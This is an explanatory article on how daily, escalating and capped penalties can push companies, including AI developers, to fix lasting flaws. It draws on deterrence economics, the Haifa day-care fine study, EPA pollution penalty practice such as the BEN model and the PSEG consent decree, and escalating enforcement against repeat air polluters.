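# Daily and escalating penalties as an incentive for AI developers to fix safety flaws

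## How a daily or escalating penalty is meant to work

A daily penalty is an amount a company owes for each day it breaks a legal requirement. Lawmakers use daily penalties in pollution control, workplace safety and data protection, where violations tend to last, as when a smokestack runs without its filter or a company keeps personal data it should have deleted. An escalating penalty grows if the violation continues or recurs. Regulators and legislators have recently begun to apply both to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whose products can also have lasting faults. For instance, a chatbot may still give dangerous medical advice months after researchers reported the problem to its developer. Such flaws often persist because fixing them costs money or because the faulty feature earns money. The penalty is meant to make waiting more expensive than remediation, which means fixing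 the flaw rather than just making a payment or a promise.

### Four kinds of penalty

A daily penalty charges a company for each day it leaves a violation unfixed. A factory without a required filter, for example, might pay €20,000 a day until it fits one. An escalating penalty increases over time or with repeat violations. It might start at €20,000 a day and double each month, or be €50,000 for a first spill and €150,000 for a third. A one-time fine punishes past conduct, so if a factory is fined €2 million for spilling solvent into a river, nothing it does afterward changes the sum.

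A coercive penalty is a threat: an authority sets the amount in an order, and the company owes it only if it disobeys. For example, an order might require a company to install a filter by 1 June or pay €20,000 for each day after that. The time before 1 June is the cure period, when the company owes nothing. The term for a coercive penalty in EU laws is "periodic penalty payment", and a 2026 Dutch order against the AI chatbot Grok set one at €100,000 a day. Most coercive penalties accrue daily and some also escalate, so the same penalty can be coercive, daily and escalating.

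The prospect of a one-time fine may well deter a company. But once an authority imposes the fine, the company owes the same amount whether it repairs the fault tomorrow or next year, so only the fear of another fine gives it a financial reason to act sooner. Under a daily penalty, the company owes more for each day it leaves the fault unrepaired, so delay costs it money.

The European Court of Justice imposed both a lump sum and a periodic penalty on France for failing to enforce fisheries rules. The Court had found France in breach in 1991, but more than a decade later inspectors were still finding undersized hake on sale in French ports. In *Commission v France, Case C-304/02* (2005), the Court reasoned that a periodic penalty suits a breach that would otherwise tend to persist, while a lump sum addresses the effects of the breach so far. France had to pay €20 million outright and, as the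 European Commission reported in *Commission welcomes Court ruling on continued failure by France* (2005), a further €57,761,250 for every six months the failure continued. This equals €316,500 a day, the rate the Commission had requested.

According to the European Court of Justice's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-304/02* (2004), Advocate General Geelhoed, who advised the Court in the case, thought a daily fine alone was not enough. Because the fine starts only after a second judgment, a state can continue its violation without cost until then, which for France meant fourteen years. A regulator that finds a violation but adds a daily sum only much later gives a company the same period without penalty. The regulator can avoid this by including the coercive penalty in its first order, or it can charge separately for the time already passed, as some pollution authorities do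 when they recover what a company gained by waiting.

### When repair pays

The usual way to reason about the size of a penalty comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated an offender as an ordinary decision-maker who breaks the law when the expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. Someone who gains Y from an offence and faces a fine f with probability p can expect a net gain of Y − pf. Becker noted that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could raise p close to 1 and set f above the gain.

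For a fault that a company could repair today, the "offence" is one more day of waiting. The gain from delay, g, is what the company saves or earns by that day:

g = rC + m + v

Here C is the cost of the repair and r the daily interest rate, so rC is the return on money the company has not yet had to spend. The daily running cost that the company avoids is m (the staff who would review a chatbot's outputs, say), and v is the daily profit that the repair would remove. If these values stay constant and the company would otherwise make the repair a day later, repairing now pays when

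p × d > g

where d is the daily penalty and p the chance of having to pay it.

In an invented example, a repair would cost a company €10 million. At 10% a year, postponing that expense is worth about €2,740 a day. The company also avoids €5,000 a day in running costs and keeps €60,000 a day in profit from the faulty feature, so g is about €67,740. The daily penalty is €100,000. If the company sees a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is €50,000 and each day of delay leaves it roughly €17,700 better off. At 80%, the expected penalty is €80,000 and each day of delay costs the company about €12,300. Delay stops being profitable at a probability of roughly 68%.

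Almost all of the gain in this example is profit from the feature. Doubling the repair bill to €20 million would add only €2,740 a day, whereas doubling v would make the penalty too small to work even if payment were certain. A regulator who considers only the engineering cost of a repair can therefore set d far too low.

The probability p combines the chances that the authority notices the violation, that it can prove the fault was still there on a given day, and that the penalty survives an appeal. The authority already knows about a persistent flaw, so proof and appeal matter most. Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of*, shows that errors in either direction weaken deterrence. Suppose the authority wrongly clears an unrepaired system 10% of the time and wrongly charges a repaired one 10% of the time. The company's incentive to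 repair then shrinks by a fifth, from €80,000 to €64,000 in the example. This is less than the gain from delay, so the company waits. Wrongful charges weaken the incentive as much as wrongful clearances do, because a company that may have to pay even after the repair gains less by making it.

For a company indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the chance of paying (p) multiplied by the fine (d). A fine of €200,000 with a 40% chance of payment deters as well as one of €100,000 with an 80% chance. Becker drew the awkward conclusion that a state could save on inspectors by imposing enormous fines rarely. In practice, statutory limits on d largely rule this out, so stronger deterrence has to come mainly from raising p.

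There is also disagreement about whether d should be based on the harm from the fault or the company's gain from delay. In the simplest case that Polinsky and Shavell discuss, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If an unrepaired fault does €40,000 of harm a day and p is 0.8, d should be €50,000. The invented company gains €67,740 a day, so it would pay the fine and leave the fault alone. On this view it would be right to, because its gain exceeds the harm. A penalty that a company pays, or budgets for, while leaving the fault in place is an absorbed cost, and a penalty based on harm is designed to allow this in some cases. A legislature that wants the repair regardless has to aim for a penalty above the gain from delay. That seems better where the harm is hard to value in money, or where the profit comes from something the law forbids outright.

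Regulators rarely know g, which is one argument for escalation. Suppose d starts at €50,000 and doubles each month. With p at 0.8, the invented company waits through the first month, when the expected penalty is €40,000 a day, and repairs the flaw at the start of the second. The authority reaches a sufficient rate without seeing the company's accounts, but the repair comes a month late. Penalties can also escalate with a company's record of offences. *Repeat Offenders and the Theory of Deterrence* (Shavell and Polinsky, 1996) uses a two-period model to show that treating repeat offenders more harshly can help deter first offences too, because a first conviction also raises the penalty for a later offence. However, many versions of the standard model give a flat or even a falling scale.

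### What a cap changes

Many daily penalties stop growing at a fixed total, the cap. Up to that point each day of delay costs money. Beyond it, delay is free again. This changes the question for a company that is prepared never to repair at all. Such a company sets the most it can expect to pay, pK, where K is the cap, against everything it would give up by repairing:

C + (m + v)/r

The second term is the present value of keeping m + v every day forever. In the example, €65,000 a day at 10% a year is worth about €237 million, and the repair adds €10 million, for a total of about €247 million. If the cap is €5 million, the company reaches it after 50 days, and at p = 0.8 it expects to pay €4 million, which is less than the repair alone costs. The expected penalty is therefore about one-sixtieth of what it would need to be, even though the daily rate passes the test.

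If the whole sum were due at once, as in pK, the cap would have to exceed €309 million to change the answer. But a penalty of €100,000 a day takes more than eight years to reach that amount, and later payments are worth less today. With those payments discounted at the same 10%, the cap would need to be around €685 million.

A cap also pushes a company either to repair the flaw at once or to pay the full penalty and leave the flaw in place. If the daily rate is high enough, repairing on day 1 costs less than repairing on day 30. Once the penalty reaches the cap, the company has no reason to repair the flaw, unless it expects a second order with a new cap, or some harsher measure, to follow.

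The assumption that profits last forever favours the company and is often wrong for software. But a short product life does not necessarily help the regulator, because a developer that will withdraw the product in a year avoids the €10 million repair altogether instead of postponing it. Before discounting, doing nothing then saves the developer €33.7 million, compared with expected uncapped penalties of €29.2 million at p = 0.8. In this example, even an uncapped daily penalty does not make the repair worthwhile for a product with less than about two years left.

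### When a fine becomes a price

All of this assumes that a penalty adds a cost and changes nothing else. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested that assumption at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four charged nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

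| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the day-care centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not decide between them. The first is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. The second is that the fine changed the social norm, turning a favour from the teacher into a service that parents could buy without guilt. A follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), tracked individual families at ten centres and again found that lateness rose,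 most of all among the families who had been late most often to begin with.

The fine was small, less than the price of an hour's babysitting, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would work. It was also flat, so a parent who was already ten minutes late paid nothing extra for another half hour. They contrast this with American day-care centres whose charges are larger and, like a daily penalty, grow with the length of the delay. By casual observation, few parents come late there.

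Fines do not always increase the behavior they penalize, as one did in the day-care study. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Online respondents who read a version of the day-care scenario also said they would be late less often under a fine, though survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior. *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) found that the effect of a fine depends on who receives the money. Participants could abandon a task and leave a partner with extra work. When the fine went to the partner, the more public-spirited participants complied less, as though they had paid for permission. When it went to the experimenter, they complied more. A penalty paid to the state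 seems closer to a fine paid to the experimenter.

The argument about guilt probably applies only weakly to companies, since the person who controls a company's budget has no teacher to face. The one about information applies well, because a company that does not know how far a regulator will go learns something about that from a small first penalty, and more from a low cap.

The closest test on organisations comes from Norwegian hospitals, where patients who were ready to leave stayed on because their municipality had no care place for them. In the 2000s, some hospitals fined the care providers for these delays. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2008) compared providers that moved between two hospitals' catchment areas. It found that delays fell when providers moved away from the hospital that used fines and rose when they moved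 towards it. So fines can worsen the behaviour they penalise in organisations, as they did among the parents in Haifa.

Four years later, Norway got the opposite result with a fee for blocked hospital beds. Before 2012 the fee began only on the tenth day, and many hospitals did not charge it. From January 2012 municipalities had to pay 4,000 kroner a day from the first day. *Using Fees to Reduce Bed-Blocking* (Kverndokk and Melberg, 2016) reports that blocked-bed days fell by 58% within a year. A Danish fee of about half that size had little effect, and most hospitals in England chose not to collect theirs. These results fit the repair condition well, since the penalty worked where d was high and p was close to 1. Norway is not a clean test, because the government also moved 560 million kroner from hospital budgets to the municipalities to fund the care. Municipalities also earn no profit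 from a blocked bed. A company that makes money from a fault would lose v by fixing it, so the same daily penalty would give it less incentive to do so.

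## Pollution penalties that count each day and take back the gain from delay

Since the 1970s the United States has counted pollution violations by the day. The Clean Air Act covers emissions from sources such as factories and power stations, and the Clean Water Act covers discharges into rivers and lakes. Both set a maximum daily penalty for each violation, and a factory that exceeds its limits for two pollutants on the same day commits two violations. Congress set both maximums at $25,000, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the two laws, adjusts them for inflation. A court can now impose up to $124,426 a day for each Clean Air Act violation and $68,445 a day for each Clean Water Act violation, according to *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

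Those are the 2025 amounts, and they still apply in 2026. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) that a government shutdown had left the statistics bureau without the October 2025 price data that the law requires for the 2026 adjustment.

EPA can also impose a penalty without going to court, but the daily amounts are lower and the total is capped. Under the Clean Water Act, it can charge up to $27,378 a day and $342,218 in total, so a single violation penalized at the full rate would reach the cap on the thirteenth day. Under the Clean Air Act, the limits are $59,114 a day and $472,901 in total, and the same violation would reach the cap on the eighth day. Serious long-running violations therefore tend to go to court, where the total has no fixed cap.

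Section 113(e) of the Clean Air Act makes it easier to prove that a violation continued on a given day. Once the authorities have notified a company of a violation and shown that it probably continued, the law presumes that it continued every day until the company, which knows its own plant best, proves that it stopped.

Under both laws, the daily count sets only the maximum penalty, and a judge or a settlement then fixes a single sum below it. For one Clean Water Act violation lasting two years, the maximum is about $50 million. Few violators pay anything close to that, so EPA's method for choosing a lower figure usually matters more than the maximum.

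### From the maximum to a demand

To calculate a settlement demand, EPA starts with the economic benefit, meaning what the company gained by breaking the law. EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) restates the agency's policy that any civil penalty should at least take that benefit back. EPA then adds a sum for gravity, which reflects factors such as the harm or risk from the pollution, the length of the violation and the size of the company. It raises the total for a history of violations or deliberate misconduct, and lowers it for cooperation or an inability to pay. Both statutes give judges a similar list of factors to consider, but judges do not have to follow EPA's formula.

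By the repair condition, a penalty equal to the benefit of delay is too small whenever the company has some chance of not paying, so the deterrence has to come from the gravity sum.

### How BEN prices a delay

To estimate the benefit, EPA staff typically use a computer model called BEN. The model compares what a company's finances would look like if it complied on time and if it complied late. The user enters the cost of the equipment, the yearly running costs, and the dates on which the company should have complied, did comply, and will pay the penalty.

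Suppose a chemical company opened a wastewater treatment plant two years after its deadline of 1 January 2022. The plant cost $4 million to build and costs $300,000 a year to run. The company pays tax at 25% and discounts future money at 8% a year. For simplicity, assume there is no inflation and the company immediately deducts the full building cost from its taxable income.

The first step is to adjust for tax. A company that spends $100 on pollution control deducts it from its taxable income and saves $25 in tax, so skipping the expense gains it only $75. After tax, the plant costs $3 million to build and $225,000 a year to run.

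The building cost is a delayed cost, because the company still paid it, but two years later, and had the use of the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8% a year, $3 million due in two years is equivalent to $3 million ÷ 1.08², or about $2,572,000, today. Postponing the construction therefore gained the company about $428,000.

The running costs for 2022 and 2023 are avoided costs, because the company will never have to pay them. BEN counts them in full, again after tax and discounted to the date when the plant should have opened.

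| Value on 1 January 2022, after tax | Plant on time | Plant two years late | Gain from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | $3,000,000 | $2,572,000 | $428,000 |
| Running it in 2022 and 2023 | $401,000 | $0 | $401,000 |
| Total | $3,401,000 | $2,572,000 | $829,000 |

Running costs from 2024 onward are the same in both versions and cancel out. The company has also had the use of the $829,000, so the last step is to add the return on it. If the company pays the penalty on 1 January 2025, three years of growth at 8% bring the benefit to about $1.04 million, which is the least EPA should accept. If the company had seen only a 50% chance of having to pay, the total penalty would have to exceed $2.09 million to make the delay unprofitable, so the gravity sum would need to be at least as large as the benefit.

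Spread over the two years, the benefit is about $1,430 a day, or 2% of the current maximum daily penalty under the Clean Water Act. So for an ordinary piece of equipment, EPA can legally charge much more than the company gained.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4% instead of 8%, postponing the construction would have gained the company only about $226,000, so companies have good reason to dispute the rate. BEN sets a business's discount rate at the average return that the business's lenders and shareholders expect, and EPA updates the model's tax, inflation and discount rates every year. The model sets the tax rate at zero for non-profit organisations because they pay no tax, as EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models* explains. At trial, EPA typically relies on a financial expert instead of BEN. The expert's analysis usually follows the same principles but, as EPA (1996) acknowledged,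 may differ in the details.

A more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy BEN is that it leaves out the profit that the violation itself brings in. In the earlier formula for the gain from delay, g = rC + m + v, BEN estimates the return on the postponed repair (rC) and the avoided running costs (m), but not this profit (v). NEWMOA's *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), a presentation from an association of state waste regulators in the American Northeast, lists these "wrongful profits" as a separate kind of benefit outside the model. EPA calls such gains illegal competitive advantage and says that none of its models cover them, so its staff must estimate them in some other way.

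This may not matter much for a late treatment plant, because the plant earns nothing and the company would have sold the same chemicals with or without it. It matters more for a faulty software feature that makes a profit. For the invented company in the previous section, a BEN-style calculation would count only €7,740 of the €67,740 gained each day before tax, about a ninth.

### Penalties agreed in advance

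EPA usually settles its large cases through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce as an order. The decree sets a timetable for the repair and stipulated penalties that the company owes if it misses a deadline. These penalties resemble coercive penalties, except that the company has agreed to the rates.

A 2002 decree with PSEG Fossil, a New Jersey power company, shows how detailed these schedules can be. In the text EPA published, a late report cost $1,000 a day. Exceeding an emission limit cost between $2,500 and $10,000 a day, depending on the size of the excess. Running a generating unit without its required pollution controls cost $10,000 a day for each violation during the first 30 days and $27,500 a day after that. The higher rate was the statutory maximum at the time, so after 30 days the company faced the full daily amount without the government having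 to argue for it before a judge.

The company owed nothing until the federal government or New Jersey sent a written demand. If it disputed the sum, it could put the money in an escrow account that earned interest for whoever won. The company could not use the money in the meantime, which removed one reason to drag out the dispute. But the two governments could also choose not to demand payment.

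### A deadline missed by four years

PSEG Fossil had agreed to the decree to settle claims that it had violated the Clean Air Act, and it paid a $1.4 million penalty. Its most polluting unit was Hudson Unit 2, a coal-fired generator in Jersey City. According to EPA's *PSEG Fossil L.L.C. Settlement* (2006), the company had to fit the unit with a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide and a baghouse to filter out soot by 31 December 2006, and a catalytic device for nitrogen oxides by 1 May 2007. In late 2005 EPA learned that the company would miss all three deadlines.

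If the unit had run every day without the three devices until the end of 2010, penalties at the daily rate of $10,000, rising to $27,500, would have come to about $116 million. But they never began to accrue, because in November 2006, a month before the first deadline, the governments and the company agreed to amend the decree and move the deadline for all three devices to 31 December 2010. The company would pay $6 million for the expected violations, which the Department of Justice's *United States Announces Clean Air Act Settlement with PSEG Fossil LLC* (2006) divides into $4.25 million for the federal government and $1.75 million for New Jersey.

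That is about $4,100 for each day of a four-year delay. At the treatment-plant example's 8% discount rate and 25% tax rate, the $6 million penalty would take back the gain from delay only if the postponed equipment cost about $30 million or less. EPA's *2007 Region 2 Compliance and Enforcement Annual Results* puts the company's total spending on corrections at about $1.1 billion. That total covers more than Hudson, but Hudson's share was very probably well above $30 million, so the cash penalty alone seems to have been smaller than the gain from delay.

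The company also had to burn cleaner coal at Hudson and keep the unit's emissions under yearly limits until the controls were ready. At its Mercer plant, it had to install one scrubber two years earlier than planned and add baghouses that the first decree had not required. It had to close two oil-fired units and spend $3.25 million on reducing soot from diesel engines.

EPA also discounted pollution cuts that came late, much as BEN discounts late payments, because it reasoned that removing a ton of pollution today does more for public health than removing a ton later. For nitrogen oxides, this left a gap of 410 tons, and the company had to give up emission allowances (tradable permits to pollute) for three times that amount. A settlement can make up for some of the harm from a delay even where the fine does not recover the gain, but only if the company has other pollution it can reduce.

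The amendment also changed the stipulated penalties. The first decree had set a specific rate for running the unit without the controls, but not for installing them late. EPA's *Amendment to Consent Decree* added intermediate dates for ordering the equipment, receiving the designs, starting construction and connecting the devices. Missing one of these dates cost $5,000 a day for 30 days and $15,000 a day thereafter, so the authorities could charge the company for falling behind years before the final deadline. Missing the final date cost $32,500 a day per violation, by then the statutory maximum, plus allowances for three times the extra pollution. The company could avoid all this by shutting the unit down by the end of 2008. The governments gave up their claims over the original deadlines only for as long as the company kept to the new schedule.

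The company installed the equipment four years after the first deadline. Its parent, PSEG, told investors in its 2010 results that the new controls at Hudson and Mercer had gone into service at the end of that year. The first decree's high and rising penalty rate had not got the work done on time, perhaps because the company expected, correctly, that the governments would renegotiate before they collected. The second schedule may have worked better because it had intermediate dates, though by then the company had also had four more years to build.

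Governments do sometimes insist on the agreed sum. The Department of Justice's *Krilich v. United States* describes an Illinois property developer who missed a decree's deadline for creating wetlands. In 1996 a district court ordered him to pay $1,307,500 in stipulated penalties, and an appeals court largely upheld the order, returning it only to correct a calculation error. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Krilich* (1997) records that the developer argued a wet June had prevented the digging, but the court answered that the deadlines had already passed in May.

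### What polluters pay, and whether it works

Most penalties are much smaller than these. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), EPA completed 3,241 civil cases in the 2011 fiscal year, and companies had to pay $168 million in fines. If all of that money came from the civil cases, the average was about $52,000, less than a day and a half of fines at the $37,500 daily maximum that then applied under both the air and the water laws. In the same year enforcement obliged companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times the fines, so for the typical violator the repair costs far more than the penalty.

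The best-known study of penalties this small, Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), found that they had a large effect. It followed 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, whether or not anyone inspected it. The mills committed 423 violations, and regulators imposed 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. That works out to about $2,700 per violation, at a time when the federal maximum for a single day was at least $25,000.

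Shimshack and Ward compared each mill's violations before and after regulators fined it or another mill in the same state. They controlled for inspections, production capacity, the season and lasting differences between mills. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. The fined mill improved slightly more than the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In the second year the statewide effect shrank to about 27%. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

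The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one, since a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1% more. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to mills being unsure how strict their regulator is and learning from what happens to their neighbours. Parents at the Haifa day-care centres may have learned from a small fine that nothing worse would follow. The mills, by contrast, were used to seeing most violations go unpunished, so they learned from even a modest fine that their regulator was stricter than they had thought. In the repair condition, this raised p. A regulator that oversees only a few companies might therefore influence all of them by penalising one, but would have to do so again before the effect faded.

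The estimate is based on only 24 fines from eight authorities, and a regulator that starts fining mills may become stricter in ways the data do not capture. The mills also reported their own violations and might have hidden more of them after a fine. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector present and found no sign of this.

A bigger limitation for daily penalties is that the study found fines made new violations rarer but did not measure whether they made companies repair lasting faults sooner. The violations were monthly excesses that a mill could largely prevent through maintenance, attention and its choice of how much to produce. Shimshack and Ward mention one earlier study that comes closer, in which the economist Louis Nadeau found that inspections and enforcement shortened the time plants spent in violation of air pollution rules. But Nadeau did not separate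 fines from other enforcement, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from fines.

Later reviews support the general finding. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded that enforcement reduces later violations both at the plants it targets and at others. It also significantly reduces emissions, so the improvement is not limited to paperwork. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack (2014) also drew on research into taxes and workplace safety. They too found important deterrent effects, but added that deterrence has limits and cannot explain all company behavior.

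Large companies may also respond to enforcement differently from small ones. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and why do plants comply?*, studied air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990. Mills owned by larger firms reacted less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions.

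## Escalating enforcement against repeat air polluters

The pulp and paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study responded to fines that averaged only $48,000. A regulator can make fines of that size more effective by basing each one on the company's record. EPA does this under the Clean Air Act by designating some plants as high priority violators (HPVs), which face more inspections and larger fines until they have resolved all their violations.

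### How a plant gets the status and loses it

State agencies carry out most inspections and issue most fines under the Act, following EPA rules. In 1998, EPA replaced the term "significant violation" with "high priority violation". Until 2014, a violation could qualify under ten general criteria or under five more for breaches of emission limits. Some criteria concerned the violation itself, such as the lack of a required permit. Another covered violations by a "chronic or recalcitrant violator", so a plant's record counted too. A plant with an unresolved violation but no high priority violation was a regular violator.

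In the working paper *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2018, revised 2019), the economists Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer calculated how regulators treated each group between 2007 and 2013.

| Average per plant per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | HPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
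| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

Regulators fined high priority violators (HPVs) more than four times as often as regular violators, and the fines were about three times as large, roughly $68,000 compared with $22,000. Some of this difference may reflect worse violations rather than harsher treatment of the same ones.

To lose high priority violator (HPV) status, a plant has to resolve every outstanding violation, including those too minor to have earned it the status. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that became an HPV after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak that included benzene in 2011. In 2012 the refinery had a small release similar to earlier ones, but the regulator doubled the fine because of its HPV status. More releases and higher fines followed until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and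 in 2013 it returned to normal treatment.

In those years EPA also kept a "watch list" of HPVs that had not resolved their violations on time. Reporters obtained the list through freedom-of-information requests and published it, which seems to have brought the plants unwelcome attention from local politicians and environmental groups.

### How a bad record can replace a large fine

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation for why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects and fines one more heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict group, and it has a chance of moving back if an inspector then finds it complying.

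*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) restates the model and chooses numbers for a laboratory test of it. In one case, complying costs a firm 200 per period, and the firm values a cost in the next period at 90% of the same cost today.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 20% | 50% |
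| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| If caught violating | Moves to strict group | Stays |
| If found complying | Stays | 90% chance of moving to lenient group |

If the regulator permanently applied the strict rules to every firm, this firm would never comply, because the expected fine of 150 is less than the 200 that compliance costs.

When firms can move between the groups, a firm in the strict group has a second reason to comply. Each period it has a 45% chance (50% × 90%) that an inspector finds it complying and the regulator moves it back. Let V₁ and V₂ be the present value of all the firm's costs, starting from the lenient and the strict group, if it violates in the first and complies in the second:

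V₁ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.2V₂ + 0.8V₁)

V₂ = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45V₁ + 0.55V₂)

The solution is V₁ ≈ 599 and V₂ ≈ 877, so moving to the lenient group saves the firm about 277. In the strict group, complying costs the firm 50 more this period than the expected fine, but a 45% chance of saving 277 next period is worth about 112 today. The firm therefore complies. If it never complied, its total costs starting from the strict group would be 1,500.

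In the long run this firm spends about 31% of its time in the strict group, so it complies that often instead of never. The regulator also inspects it less, in 29% of periods rather than 50%. Economists call this combination of more compliance and fewer inspections "leverage".

A firm's incentive to comply in the strict group comes mostly from the chance to leave it. If a good inspection gives the firm a 90% chance of leaving, it would comply at any cost up to about 352, more than twice the expected fine. If the chance drops to 10%, the limit falls to about 172, and the firm in the example stops complying. In theory, making the strict group permanent for habitual offenders can strengthen deterrence. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes record violations at compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the permanent group.

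The model also implies, awkwardly, that the firms with the better status are the ones breaking the law, since the firm in the example violates the rules whenever it is in the lenient group. Only a firm whose compliance costs are below 10 always complies.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who chose between complying and violating and earned a median of $12.75. In the case described above, the model predicts that everyone violates in the lenient group and nobody does in the strict one. The students violated 89% of the time in the lenient group and 37% in the strict one. When the chance of moving back was only 10%, the model predicts that everyone violates in the strict group, but the students did so 49% of the time. A higher chance of moving back therefore reduced violations in the strict group by 12 percentage points, instead of the predicted 100. The students made the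 less profitable choice mostly when the two options paid about the same, and companies with more at stake might calculate more carefully.

There is less evidence from real companies. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected violators more often for one or two quarters, much as Harrington's model assumes. They also cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites in which inspections only slightly deterred later violations.

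Harrington's results also depend on his assumptions that all firms have the same compliance costs and that the regulator knows them. Raymond's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1999) shows that the results do not always hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory dealing*, by Heyes and Rickman, offers a different explanation of the same puzzle, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in order to get more compliance elsewhere. If so, a low fine may be part of a bargain rather than the first step of an escalation.

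Another reason to base penalties on a firm's record, according to Blundell and colleagues, is that regulators dislike imposing fines. Large fines are politically difficult, and a plant fined for a first violation has not had time to make a repair. A regulator could instead fine only plants that had a violation in the last period and did nothing to fix it. In the simplest version of their model, this threat produces the same repairs as a flat fine, and no plant has to pay.

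### What a repair costs a plant, and what it avoids

In Harrington's model, a firm decides each period whether to comply. A plant that needs new pollution controls instead decides whether to make one large investment to avoid years of possible fines. Blundell and colleagues built a model of this choice and fitted it to EPA data on 107,705 plants, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations from the start of 2007 to the third quarter of 2013. The plants came from seven sectors, including mining, utilities and manufacturing. About 88% of them stayed in compliance throughout, 7% were regular violators at some point but never high priority violators (HPVs), and 4% were HPVs for at least one quarter.

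In the model, a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. It invests if

X < β(L₀ − L₁)

Here X is the cost of investing that quarter, which varies with the plant's circumstances. L₀ is the total cost the plant expects from the next quarter on if it waits, and L₁ is the same total if it invests now. The discount factor β is about 0.987 a quarter, or 0.95 a year. Of the HPVs that had invested in the previous quarter, only 49% returned to compliance, while 26% became regular violators and 25% remained HPVs.

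Blundell and colleagues used the records to estimate a plant's chances of an inspection, a fine, a new violation or a change of status. These chances depended on the plant's current status, its investments in the past two quarters, its region, its industry and the likely harm from its pollution. They also depended on the violations it had accumulated since it was last in compliance, with each one counting 10% less every quarter. The researchers did not try to model what regulators want. In the model, plant operators know the estimated chances and plan accordingly.

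The records do not contain the cost of an investment, so the model estimates it from plants' behaviour. If plants tend to invest once doing so would save them a certain amount in expected fines, the investment probably costs about that much. Enforcement escalates more sharply in some regions and industries than in others, which helps separate the effect of fines from the effect of the status itself.

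One version of the model assumes that all plants have the same costs. The other lets costs differ and estimates the share of plants with each of 10,001 possible combinations of costs, using the shares that best match how plants were spread across the three statuses and how often they invested. Six combinations account for nearly 98% of plants, and the table includes the two most common.

| Cost to the plant, as an equivalent fine | All plants alike | Largest group (44% of plants) | Second-largest group (17%) |
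|---|---|---|---|
| One investment | $480,000 | $450,000 | $218,300 |
| One quarter with HPV status | $10,900 | $5,600 | $38,500 |
| One inspection | $8,200 | $37,400 | A gain of about $73,100 |

The cost of HPV status is in addition to the extra fines and inspections, and Blundell and colleagues suggest that it reflects damage to the plant's reputation. The inspection figures are less reliable. The $8,200 estimate is not statistically different from zero, and it is hard to believe that a sixth of plants would pay $73,100 for an inspection.

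All these amounts are expressed as the equivalent in fines, and a fine can cost a plant more than the fine itself, for example in legal fees. According to survey data, the average plant spends $1.1 million on air pollution equipment. If an investment really costs that much, each dollar of fines costs a plant the same as $2.30 of other spending. Blundell and colleagues put the figure closer to $3 because the survey probably understates the cost of an investment.

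A rough calculation from these averages shows why HPV status matters to plants that do not have it. A regular violator pays $610 a quarter in fines. Even if it paid this forever, the fines would be worth only about $48,000 today, a tenth of the cost of an investment. Each quarter, an HPV pays $8,050 in fines and loses another $10,900 from the status. If these losses continued forever, they would be worth about $1.5 million today.

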